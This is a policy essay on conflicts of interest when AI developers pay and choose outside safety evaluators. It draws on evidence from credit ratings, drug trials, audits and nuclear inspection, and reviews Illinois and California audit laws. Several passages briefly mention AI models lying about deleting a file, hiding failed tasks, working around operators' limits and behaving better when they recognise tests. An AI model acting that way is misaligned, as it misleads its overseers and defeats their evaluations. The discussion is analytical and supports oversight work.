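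The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that having borrowers pay for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and points out that better-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often even in the 2008 crisis. That counts in the agencies' favour, but it doesn't rule out inflated ratings, because an agency that graded every bond one category too high would still rank them correctly. Similarly, a lenient AI evaluator might correctly say that one model is safer than another while understating the danger of both.

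Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher returns. Regulations make it expensive for some investors to hold poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn more without breaking the rules. Having investors pay instead of issuers had replaced one bias with another. A pooled fund for AI evaluators might have the same problem if it relied on businesses eager to use the newest models.

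### Drug studies

Manufacturers pay for much of the research on whether their own drugs and medical devices work. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked well, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked well, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

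The conclusions of the sponsored studies also agreed less often with the results in the same paper. Sponsored and other studies did not differ on most of the usual checks of method, and sponsored studies were better at hiding from participants and doctors who was taking which drug. A checklist of good practice would therefore have missed much of the bias. A report on an AI model could have a similar problem if its tests were sound but its summary was more favorable than the results justified.

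The findings on side effects are the nearest thing in medicine to a safety evaluation, but they are too limited to support a conclusion. Only four papers covered them, and the estimate was compatible with sponsored studies being anywhere from about a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results on harm.

Companies may also sponsor mainly drugs that already look promising, which would make favourable results common even without bias. To account for this, Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) compares trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, it reports that the antidepressant Effexor, made by Wyeth, did better than its rival Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much by themselves,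 but MedPath's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* reports that across 509 trials, a drug looked about 50% more effective when its manufacturer was paying.

Oostrom attributes an important part of this to selective publication. Trials that went badly for the sponsor were less likely to appear in journals, so the published record could mislead even if every published trial was honest. The effect has shrunk since 2005, as more researchers have had to register trials before starting them, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. On this evidence, an AI company's power to stop an evaluator from publishing could matter as much as the fee.

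Adda, Decker and Ottaviani report a more reassuring result in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials*. Researchers who massage their data tend to produce many results that only just reach statistical significance. Adda and his colleagues found no such cluster in drug trials on a public American registry. They found more significant results in small companies' late trials than they could explain, but almost no such excess in large companies' late trials. Registered trials are the hardest to hide, so the lack of a cluster fits Oostrom's finding that registration reduces the bias.

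A company can also get the answers it wants without influencing anyone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose views and methods already suit them and don't interfere with the work. Ten AI evaluators might honestly disagree about what counts as deception by a model. If a developer hires the two with the narrowest definitions, both can write what they think and the developer will still look good. Readers would learn nothing about the other eight from disclosure of the fee. Assigning evaluators at random would address this problem, unlike paying the same two from a pool.

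Carbon offset audits provide weaker evidence that payment affects what reviewers report. Offset projects sell credits for reducing emissions, and they choose and pay the auditors who confirm the reductions. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. Coglianese and Giles concluded that auditors whom the projects select and pay cannot vouch for the credits, largely because of "economic incentives and an unconscious bias", as Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) quotes them. Verra, the registry that listed the projects, objected that its critics seemed to have started from their conclusion, according to reddmonitor's *Caveat emptor*. The study shows that auditors approved bad projects,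 but it does not establish that payment was the reason, because it sampled only projects with known problems and had no comparison group whose auditors were paid by someone else.

### Bias in honest judgement

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most biased audits come from accountants who believe what they write, unlike the reviewer in the model, who knowingly softens her report. In one experiment, they gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear answer. They asked half to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they had been hired by a company doing business with it. Those who imagined working for the audited company were on average about 30% more likely to approve its accounts.

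In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether people could set aside a bias towards the side they worked for. Participants valued a company on behalf of one side in a sale, then gave a private estimate that earned them more if it was accurate. The private estimates still leaned towards that side, which suggests that the participants believed their own valuations.

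These exercises used imaginary clients, so they are good evidence that the bias arises easily, but not of how large it is in a real audit. Drug trials offer some support from practice. An author writing in ProMarket, an economics publication, found that the sponsor's advantage was larger for drugs with distinctive side effects. Such effects can reveal to a doctor which patients are taking the sponsor's drug, and the doctor may then unintentionally judge those patients' progress more generously.

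If this kind of bias is common among AI evaluators, the threat of exposure will have less effect than the model suggests, because a reviewer who believes her report doesn't expect to be exposed. Gujarat's auditors responded to the new system partly because many had been making up their readings, and people can stop doing that when they no longer gain from it. But when a transcript shows an AI model deleting a file and then giving a false account of it, an evaluator has to decide whether the model lied or was confused, and a bonus for accuracy is hard to design when nobody knows the right answer. It would probably help more to give some of the transcripts to a second evaluator who doesn't know which company made the model.

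### When reputation keeps reviewers honest

Under the model, a reviewer with many clients will protect her reputation, and some studies of auditors support this. In *Does Size Matter?* (2000), Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis found no sign that offices of the largest American accounting firms were more lenient with the clients that provided most of their income. If anything, the offices were stricter with their largest clients. Mark DeFond and colleagues (2002) similarly found that auditors who earned more from consulting for a struggling company were no less likely to warn that it might fail. Both studies concluded that auditors' concern for their reputation and fear of lawsuits outweighed their interest in the fees.

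In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, so reputation had some value. But it plainly wasn't enough to keep reports accurate there, or at Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002 after approving the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the account was worth far more to the Houston partners who handled it. The relevant q × R is therefore that of the person who signs the report, who may lose her best client long before her firm loses its reputation.

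AI evaluators have less reason than accountants to fear that a lenient report will be exposed. Accountants can expect investors to sue them if a company fails, and a company's failure is hard to miss. A model's rare fault may never appear in public, or may appear only after the developer has replaced the model. The evidence that would expose a lenient report also often belongs to the developer. But there are few evaluators, they are well known, and they watch one another closely. METR's reputation matters a great deal to it because its donors pay for credible reports.

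### What is known about AI evaluations

No published study seems to have compared what AI evaluators report when the developer pays them and when someone else does. Research on money in AI has mostly measured other things. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) shows that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another, but not whether their findings favour the funders. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) distinguishes tests by a model's developer from tests by outsiders, but does not compare outsiders by who paid them.

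The closest evidence comes from medical software. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* combines studies of AI that looks for broken bones in medical images. In four studies with industry funding, the software caught 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in eleven studies without it. But it correctly cleared 86% of the cases without a fracture in the industry-funded studies, compared with 90% in the others. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, and software that flags more images as showing fractures will produce this pattern whoever pays for the study.

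*Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* reports that some of the most favourable claims about newer uses of stroke software came from manufacturers, while independent comparisons found that rival products performed about equally well. This looks like a sponsorship effect, but the manufacturers and the independent researchers ran different tests. For many products, there is little independent evidence to compare with the manufacturer's. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software that reads eye scans, only 50 of 131 studies were independent of the manufacturer.

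The claim that payment softens reports on advanced AI models is therefore an inference from other fields. The inference is reasonable, because developers choose their evaluators, outsiders can seldom repeat the work, and the seriousness of a finding is often a matter of opinion. These conditions were associated with bias in the other fields. The size of the effect is unknown, and in some cases funding might make reports harsher, since a donor who supports an evaluator because he fears AI may prefer an alarming report to a dull one.

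Advice to AI companies already relies on the inference. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends choosing reviewers who sell the company nothing else, since a reviewer who also works as its consultant might wrongly find that the company had followed its own safety rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the outcome. A flat fee would satisfy the second condition, but the reviewer could still lose the next contract, so p × V would hardly change.

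### How to measure the effect

A randomised experiment could measure whether payment changes what evaluators report, instead of inferring it. Researchers would train copies of a model to have known faults, such as hiding a failed task from the user, and mix them with ordinary copies. Having planted the faults, the researchers would know the right answer, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. They would then randomly divide the evaluations into three groups. In the first, the developer would choose and pay the evaluator. In the second, the researchers would assign the evaluator and the developer would pay. In the third, the researchers would assign the evaluator and a fund would pay.

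Comparing the first two groups would show what the developer gains from choosing its evaluator, and comparing the last two would show the effect of payment alone, which the Gujarat study could not show. Every evaluator would need the same time, access and technical help. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of software for fungal infections, points out that a tool can score higher when its own developers operate it, because they know how to use it. An evaluator on good terms with an AI company might get better help and find more faults, which would hide any softening of its report.

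The evaluators would give the researchers a draft before the developer saw it, so that the researchers could measure what changed after the developer commented. Readers who didn't know who had paid would score how serious each report made the fault sound. If evaluators paid by the fund reported 80% of the planted faults and those paid by the developer reported 60%, each group would need about 80 evaluations of faulty models for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Because the field has so few evaluators, each would have to do several short evaluations, and the researchers would need more evaluations in total to allow for this repetition.

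The hardest part would be making evaluators believe that the developer might hire them again. For that, they would need to agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing which assignments were tests. Developers would also have to agree, and would risk learning that their own evaluations deserved less trust. A simpler study would copy the experiment on accountants. Researchers could send the same ambiguous transcripts to a hundred evaluators, tell half to imagine that the developer had hired them and half that an insurer had, and ask how dangerous the behaviour was. This would take only weeks and require no company's permission, but it would measure only bias in judgement, not the effect of fearing the loss of a client.

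## Which safeguards from other fields carry over to AI developers

Companies and lawmakers are already copying arrangements that older industries use to keep overseers honest. Bak-Coleman points out that embedded evaluation borrows from the inspectors who work inside American nuclear plants, and a new Illinois law on AI audits borrows from accounting. These arrangements depend on conditions in their original fields, several of which AI developers lack.

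### What the safeguards depend on

American stock exchanges generally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent of its managers. Outsiders can measure how well these directors meet their aim by comparing the company's profits and share price with those of its rivals. Stockholders who dislike the results can sue the directors, vote them out or sell to a bidder who will replace them. The safeguard can still fail, as it did at Enron, where most of the directors were outsiders and approved some of the deals that ruined the company.

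Financial audit has more safeguards. The client pays the auditor, but the law requires every listed company to buy an audit. Accounting rules settle most questions before the auditor arrives. A large firm audits hundreds of companies and can withstand losing one, and investors can sue it for bad work. After Enron, Congress made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, stopped auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a regulator to recheck samples of auditors' work. The profession has a century of practice, yet in 2023 the regulator's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they examined, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

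The state employs the reviewers at nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long posted inspectors at each site, usually at least two. The operator cannot choose or dismiss them, and federal rules entitle them to the same immediate access as a regular employee. They must move to another site after some years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. Operators pay most of the Commission's costs through compulsory fees. If the inspectors find something dangerous, the Commission can order a shutdown.

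In drug trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results while the trial is still running. The manufacturer often picks and pays the members, but before the trial starts, a charter sets out what they will see, when they will meet and what difference between the groups would justify stopping. In December 2006, one such committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its heart drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug made no difference, chance would produce so large a gap in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib almost at once, although it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the drug.

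The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and holds about three-quarters of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation's formal position is similar, but a Danish public authority supervises foundations like Novo Nordisk's and can remove their directors in serious cases. Novo Nordisk also sells established medicines at a profit, so it does not need new investors to survive. In autumn 2025 the foundation demanded a new board after the company lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly. Seven directors left, and the foundation's chair also became chair of the company's board. The case shows that a foundation can use its votes decisively, but because the dispute was about commercial performance, it is weak evidence of what a foundation would do if its mission required a loss.

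The table tests each condition against OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Do AI developers meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | An aim that outsiders can measure | For profit, yes; for the mission, no |
| | Owners who can sue and replace directors | Some can sue; ordinary investors cannot replace either board |
| Financial audit | A legal duty to buy one | In Illinois, from 2028 |
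| | Settled standards | No |
| | Many clients for each auditor | No |
| | A regulator of auditors | In part, in California, by 2029 |
| | Auditors' fear of lawsuits | Untested |
| Nuclear inspectors | Employment by the state | No |
| | Access by legal right | In part, in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Data monitoring committees | A charter and stopping rules set beforehand | In part; developers write their own thresholds and can change them |
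| Foundation ownership | Public supervision | At OpenAI, yes; Anthropic's trust has no similar supervisor |
| | A mature business that pays its own way | No |

### The gaps that matter most

A missing condition is less serious if something else can serve the same purpose, but a large number of clients is hard to replace. If six developers each buy one audit a year and three specialist firms share the work equally, each firm has two clients. The reviewer in the invented example needed more than thirteen for honesty to pay. An AI auditor can look for other customers, such as banks and hospitals that use the models, but many of them will also do business with the developers, as Accenture does.

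Auditors also come from a small pool of experts, which cooling-off periods shrink further. Kevin Werbach, who directs a University of Pennsylvania centre on AI accountability, told CNBC that the field of evaluators was "not robust enough right now". More money would help, but training people takes years, and the developers are hiring from the same pool.

A deeper difficulty is that even an honest expert can find only what the test methods can detect. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a bank account holds the same sum whether or not an auditor is looking at it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to be sure results mean much outside the specific settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testing moves from a model to a system of many agents. Mallen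 did think there was fairly strong evidence that current models were not gaming their tasks for any very long-term goal, so the tests have some value.

Unsettled test methods limit what an audit can establish. Ordinary audit work can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether anyone overruled them. But the company in the launch example might pass such an audit easily, because it ran its tests, recorded that the model sometimes worked around its operators' limits, and followed its own procedure for deciding to launch. The audit would still not establish whether the model is dangerous.

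Unlike nuclear inspectors, AI evaluators have to consider whether the developer will invite them back. Adan and colleagues distinguish shortages that more resources would fix from those that require a change in who controls the resources. Access to an unreleased model belongs in the second group, because only the developer can grant it.

Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot take the reactor to a rival, but OpenAI's staff nearly took most of the company's expertise to Microsoft in 2023. Applying the same rules to every developer in a country would reduce this problem much more than a stricter contract at one company, though staff could still move abroad.

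In most of these fields, the people who suffer from a failure also have some power over the overseer. Investors who lose money in an accounting fraud can sue the auditors. The people who would suffer from a dangerous AI model are mostly neither stockholders nor customers, and they have no say over who reviews it. Nuclear power has the same problem, which is largely why the state employs the inspectors. Federal law has also required operators since 1957 to carry insurance for accidents, which gives insurers a financial reason to want to learn of problems early. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide soon whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require specific cover when they buy AI systems themselves. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident would be a better client for an evaluator than the developer is.

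### Where AI developers are better placed

Some safeguards on AI developers are stronger than their counterparts in other fields. Directors of ordinary listed companies usually own shares, but Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake. A data monitoring committee normally only recommends stopping a trial, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself. METR can fund its work with donations, which no accounting firm does.

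Software is also easier to recheck than most things, including drug trials, where a patient cannot start again on the other drug. A developer can store an exact copy of a model, so a second team can repeat a test on that copy a year later, using the first team's complete transcripts. The kind of rechecking that helped in Gujarat is therefore technically easy, if the developer allows it.

The drug-trial charter may be the easiest safeguard to copy, because it does not change who pays or who owns the company. Before a model finishes training, the committee and the company could agree to delay its launch if it works around its limits in more than 20 of 10,000 set tasks and nobody can explain why. If testers then count 45, the directors would not have to argue about whether that is a lot while customers are waiting. The rule would catch only faults that somebody had thought of, and only if the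 model did not recognise the tasks as tests. It would also need protection against late changes. If the company had published the rule and had to explain any amendment, outsiders could at least see such changes.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315, a law from July 2026, is the first state law to require an outside audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as unique among the three state regimes for advanced AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them.

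The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires an annual third-party audit of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement applies from January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, for example, it could not hire Goodfire for this audit, though OpenAI could. A tie like Accenture's, based on buying and selling services, is harder to classify. The auditor must disclose individual staff members' conflicts of interest in its report, but the law does not automatically exclude those people.

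The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. No evaluator has had this right before. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The clause does not mention access to the models themselves, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests would have to argue that the audit could not be done properly without them.

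The auditor mainly reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. A developer with a weak framework could therefore still pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have enough authority. The pilots at OpenAI leave out this process audit.

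Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and a state agency also receive the redacted copy. The developer may redact only what it must to protect interests such as trade secrets or security, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Still, the officials who enforce the law may have to judge compliance from a document the developer has edited.

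The penalties are small compared with the sums at stake. A first violation, including a failure to have the audit done, costs at most $1 million, and later ones at most $3 million each. In the launch example, the two-month delay would cost stockholders $3 billion, a thousand times the $3 million maximum. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Customers might punish a company that skipped its audit far more heavily than the state could.

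The law protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or someone in the company with the relevant responsibility, but it doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an engineer who noticed a false statement in the audit papers might reasonably report it to the attorney general without telling the auditor, although other laws may protect her if she does tell the auditor.

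### What California adds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related laws on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of one. That law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free of the assessed company's control, and it must have procedures for suspending a designation over conflicts of interest or false statements. Each organisation must report each year on funding changes that bear on its independence.

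Developers do not have to hire an audit organisation, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer that does hire one may choose it and pay it reasonable market rates, but may not tie the fee to the result. Developers have one legal reason to get an audit, because in a lawsuit over harm a court may take account of an audit done to a recognised standard, though the audit will not settle the case. This also gives them a reason to prefer a lenient audit.

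The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), describes an earlier version of the bill, under which a commission would have written a minimum safety standard and a higher one. Two of the commission's seven members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI. The final law has no commission, and the agency must instead convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. BSA, a trade association for software companies, had objected that the state risked favouring particular methods before they were ready. Given what evaluators say about their own tests, that is a fair objection to setting detailed standards now, but it is a weaker objection to setting rules about who may act as an auditor.

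According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), another California law requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits that the law covers. SB 813 defines such audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. It must also decline the work if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The state can remove an auditor that breaks these rules from the register.

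METR's evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic in November would have broken the first rule if the assessment had been an audit of this kind. It probably was not, since METR was assessing risk, not compliance with state law. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of the audit and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The legislature removed both bans, which presumably makes it easier to find auditors but also lets them work for a company shortly before or after auditing it.

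Illinois and California have each adopted part of the accounting model. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but has no regulator to oversee them, while California will regulate auditors but doesn't require developers to use them. Both states still let the company choose its auditor.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In October, when the act was still a bill, CNBC reported that independent verification organisations were one of its main provisions. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and helped draft the federal bill, had proposed a market in which the government licenses these organisations. Developers would presumably choose among the licensed organisations and pay them. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says government oversight is essential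 because evaluators that rely on developers for income could otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". If the government can withdraw a reviewer's licence, the reviewer has a reason to be rigorous even at the risk of losing a client, but only if the government can detect lax reviews.

OpenAI supports the verification provision. Illinois could accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal audits were at least substantially equivalent. A weak federal law would not automatically release developers from the Illinois audit unless Congress overrode state law.

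OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026. NPR reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Each company chooses its own auditor or evaluator, and either pays it or finds one with other funding. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the executives for policing themselves. The accord sets no penalty for breaking the promise, though a company that did so would suffer embarrassment.

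| Measure | Must developers have an outside audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, at market rates |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Presumably the developer, from the register | Presumably the developer |
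| FRONTIER Act | Not yet law | Presumably the developer, from licensed organisations | Presumably the developer |
| White House accord | Only as a voluntary promise | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's donors |

Anthropic has asked for more than any of these. In June it proposed a framework, which the California committee quotes, under which the law would require developers to engage a qualified evaluator. The evaluator would publish a review of the company's risk report and say where it disagreed. The law would generally not limit what the evaluator could publish, except to protect confidential information, but the developer would apparently still choose its evaluator. Four months later Anthropic was reserving the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. A company can sincerely want a rule for the whole industry that it won't adopt alone, because under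 such a rule candid reports would harm its rivals as much as they harm the company.

### Who else could pay and choose

Three arrangements would take at least one of those powers away from the developer. The table compares them on the conditions AI developers most clearly lack.

| Condition | Pooled industry fund | Assignment by a public body | State-employed inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income does not depend on the developer under review | Yes | Yes, if the body also fixes the fee | Yes |
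| The developer does not choose the reviewer | Only if the fund assigns reviewers | Yes | Yes |
| Access does not need consent | No | Only if a law grants it | Yes, with a law like the nuclear rules |
| Enough experts without ties | No, though it can pay for training | No | No, and public pay makes hiring harder |
| Settled test methods | Can pay for research | Needs some agreement to judge competence | Can write rules, perhaps too early |
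| Staff cannot escape by moving | No | Only if every developer is covered | Only if every developer is covered |
| Somebody answers for outsiders | Depends on who runs the fund | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle |

A pooled fund is the smallest change, and Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government money in the long run. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because from 2027 each large developer must pay a share of the cost of administering the law, and the legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge. Fees are only part of the cost, however. An article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the model METR used came from the same family as the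 one that took part in the attack. A fund could have paid for the credits, but it could not so easily have supplied a different model, because sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a rival's system would have raised a confidentiality problem.

The main objection to a pool is that its funders may end up controlling it. If the two largest developers contributed most of the money and held seats on its board, an evaluator that had offended both would have little hope of further work from any developer, not just from those two. A compulsory levy with independent trustees would reduce that danger, since no contributor could threaten to leave. But the developer would still choose the reviewer and control access, and the Gujarat researchers doubted that a central fund would do much while the factory chose its own auditor.

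The public body could take the choice of evaluator away from the developer by drawing evaluators by lot from a register like California's. A lottery works best when the evaluators are interchangeable. Gujarat's auditors all took the same readings, but SecureBio tests biological risks and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, so neither could easily replace the other. The body would have to hold a separate draw for each specialism, where there may be only two or three candidates, some with recent ties to the developer.

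In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products. The final law required a study instead, and the regulator never adopted the idea. Critics argued that investors might take an assigned rating for the government's own opinion. California's legislators seem to have had the same worry, because SB 813 makes the state agency declare that it does not endorse any AI system. Critics also argued that rating agencies sure of getting work would have less reason to do it well. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would address that problem, but only where someone can tell which assessments were accurate.

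Inspectors employed by the state would have the strongest position, because they would not need a contract, an invitation or a donor, and the public could hold somebody responsible for their work. The usual objection is that governments cannot hire the right people. An American civil servant on the ordinary pay scale earns at most about $200,000 a year, and a researcher who can study an advanced model's training may earn several times that at a developer. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit some of these researchers, but it is less clear that governments could recruit and retain enough of them to keep inspectors at every large developer permanently. Smaller countries would find it harder still. Adan and colleagues found that in three joint tests by government institutes, the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's contributed tasks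 and translations.

State employment does not prevent capture either. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to close it for inspection by the end of December. The operator wanted to keep running, and the Commission let it continue until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the reactor's steel lid. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the Commission had made this decision largely to spare the operator's finances. No one at the Commission needed the operator's fee, and inspectors had been working at the plant all along, but officials had come to treat the operator's cost of closing a few weeks earlier as their concern.

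With AI, the government might have a more direct interest in the answer. It buys AI systems for the armed forces, and its leaders want American companies to stay ahead. OpenAI has also proposed giving it a 5% stake in each leading developer. At Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, 5% would be worth about $65 billion, and a delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the Treasury $6.5 billion on paper. Illinois would bar a private auditor with such a stake from auditing the company. If the government took the shares and also sent the inspectors, it would need a body between the two that the shareholding side could not direct.

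The better arrangement probably combines the three: a compulsory levy for funding, a public body to assign specialists, and a small permanent staff of inspectors with a legal right of access, who would know when to call in the specialists. Illinois and California have already passed parts of this, but none that let anyone outside the company stop a launch. Dario Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, as it can ground an aircraft. Without that kind of power, the company in the launch example could release its model regardless of the assigned specialist's report, even if she had secure pay, full access and no ties to the developer.
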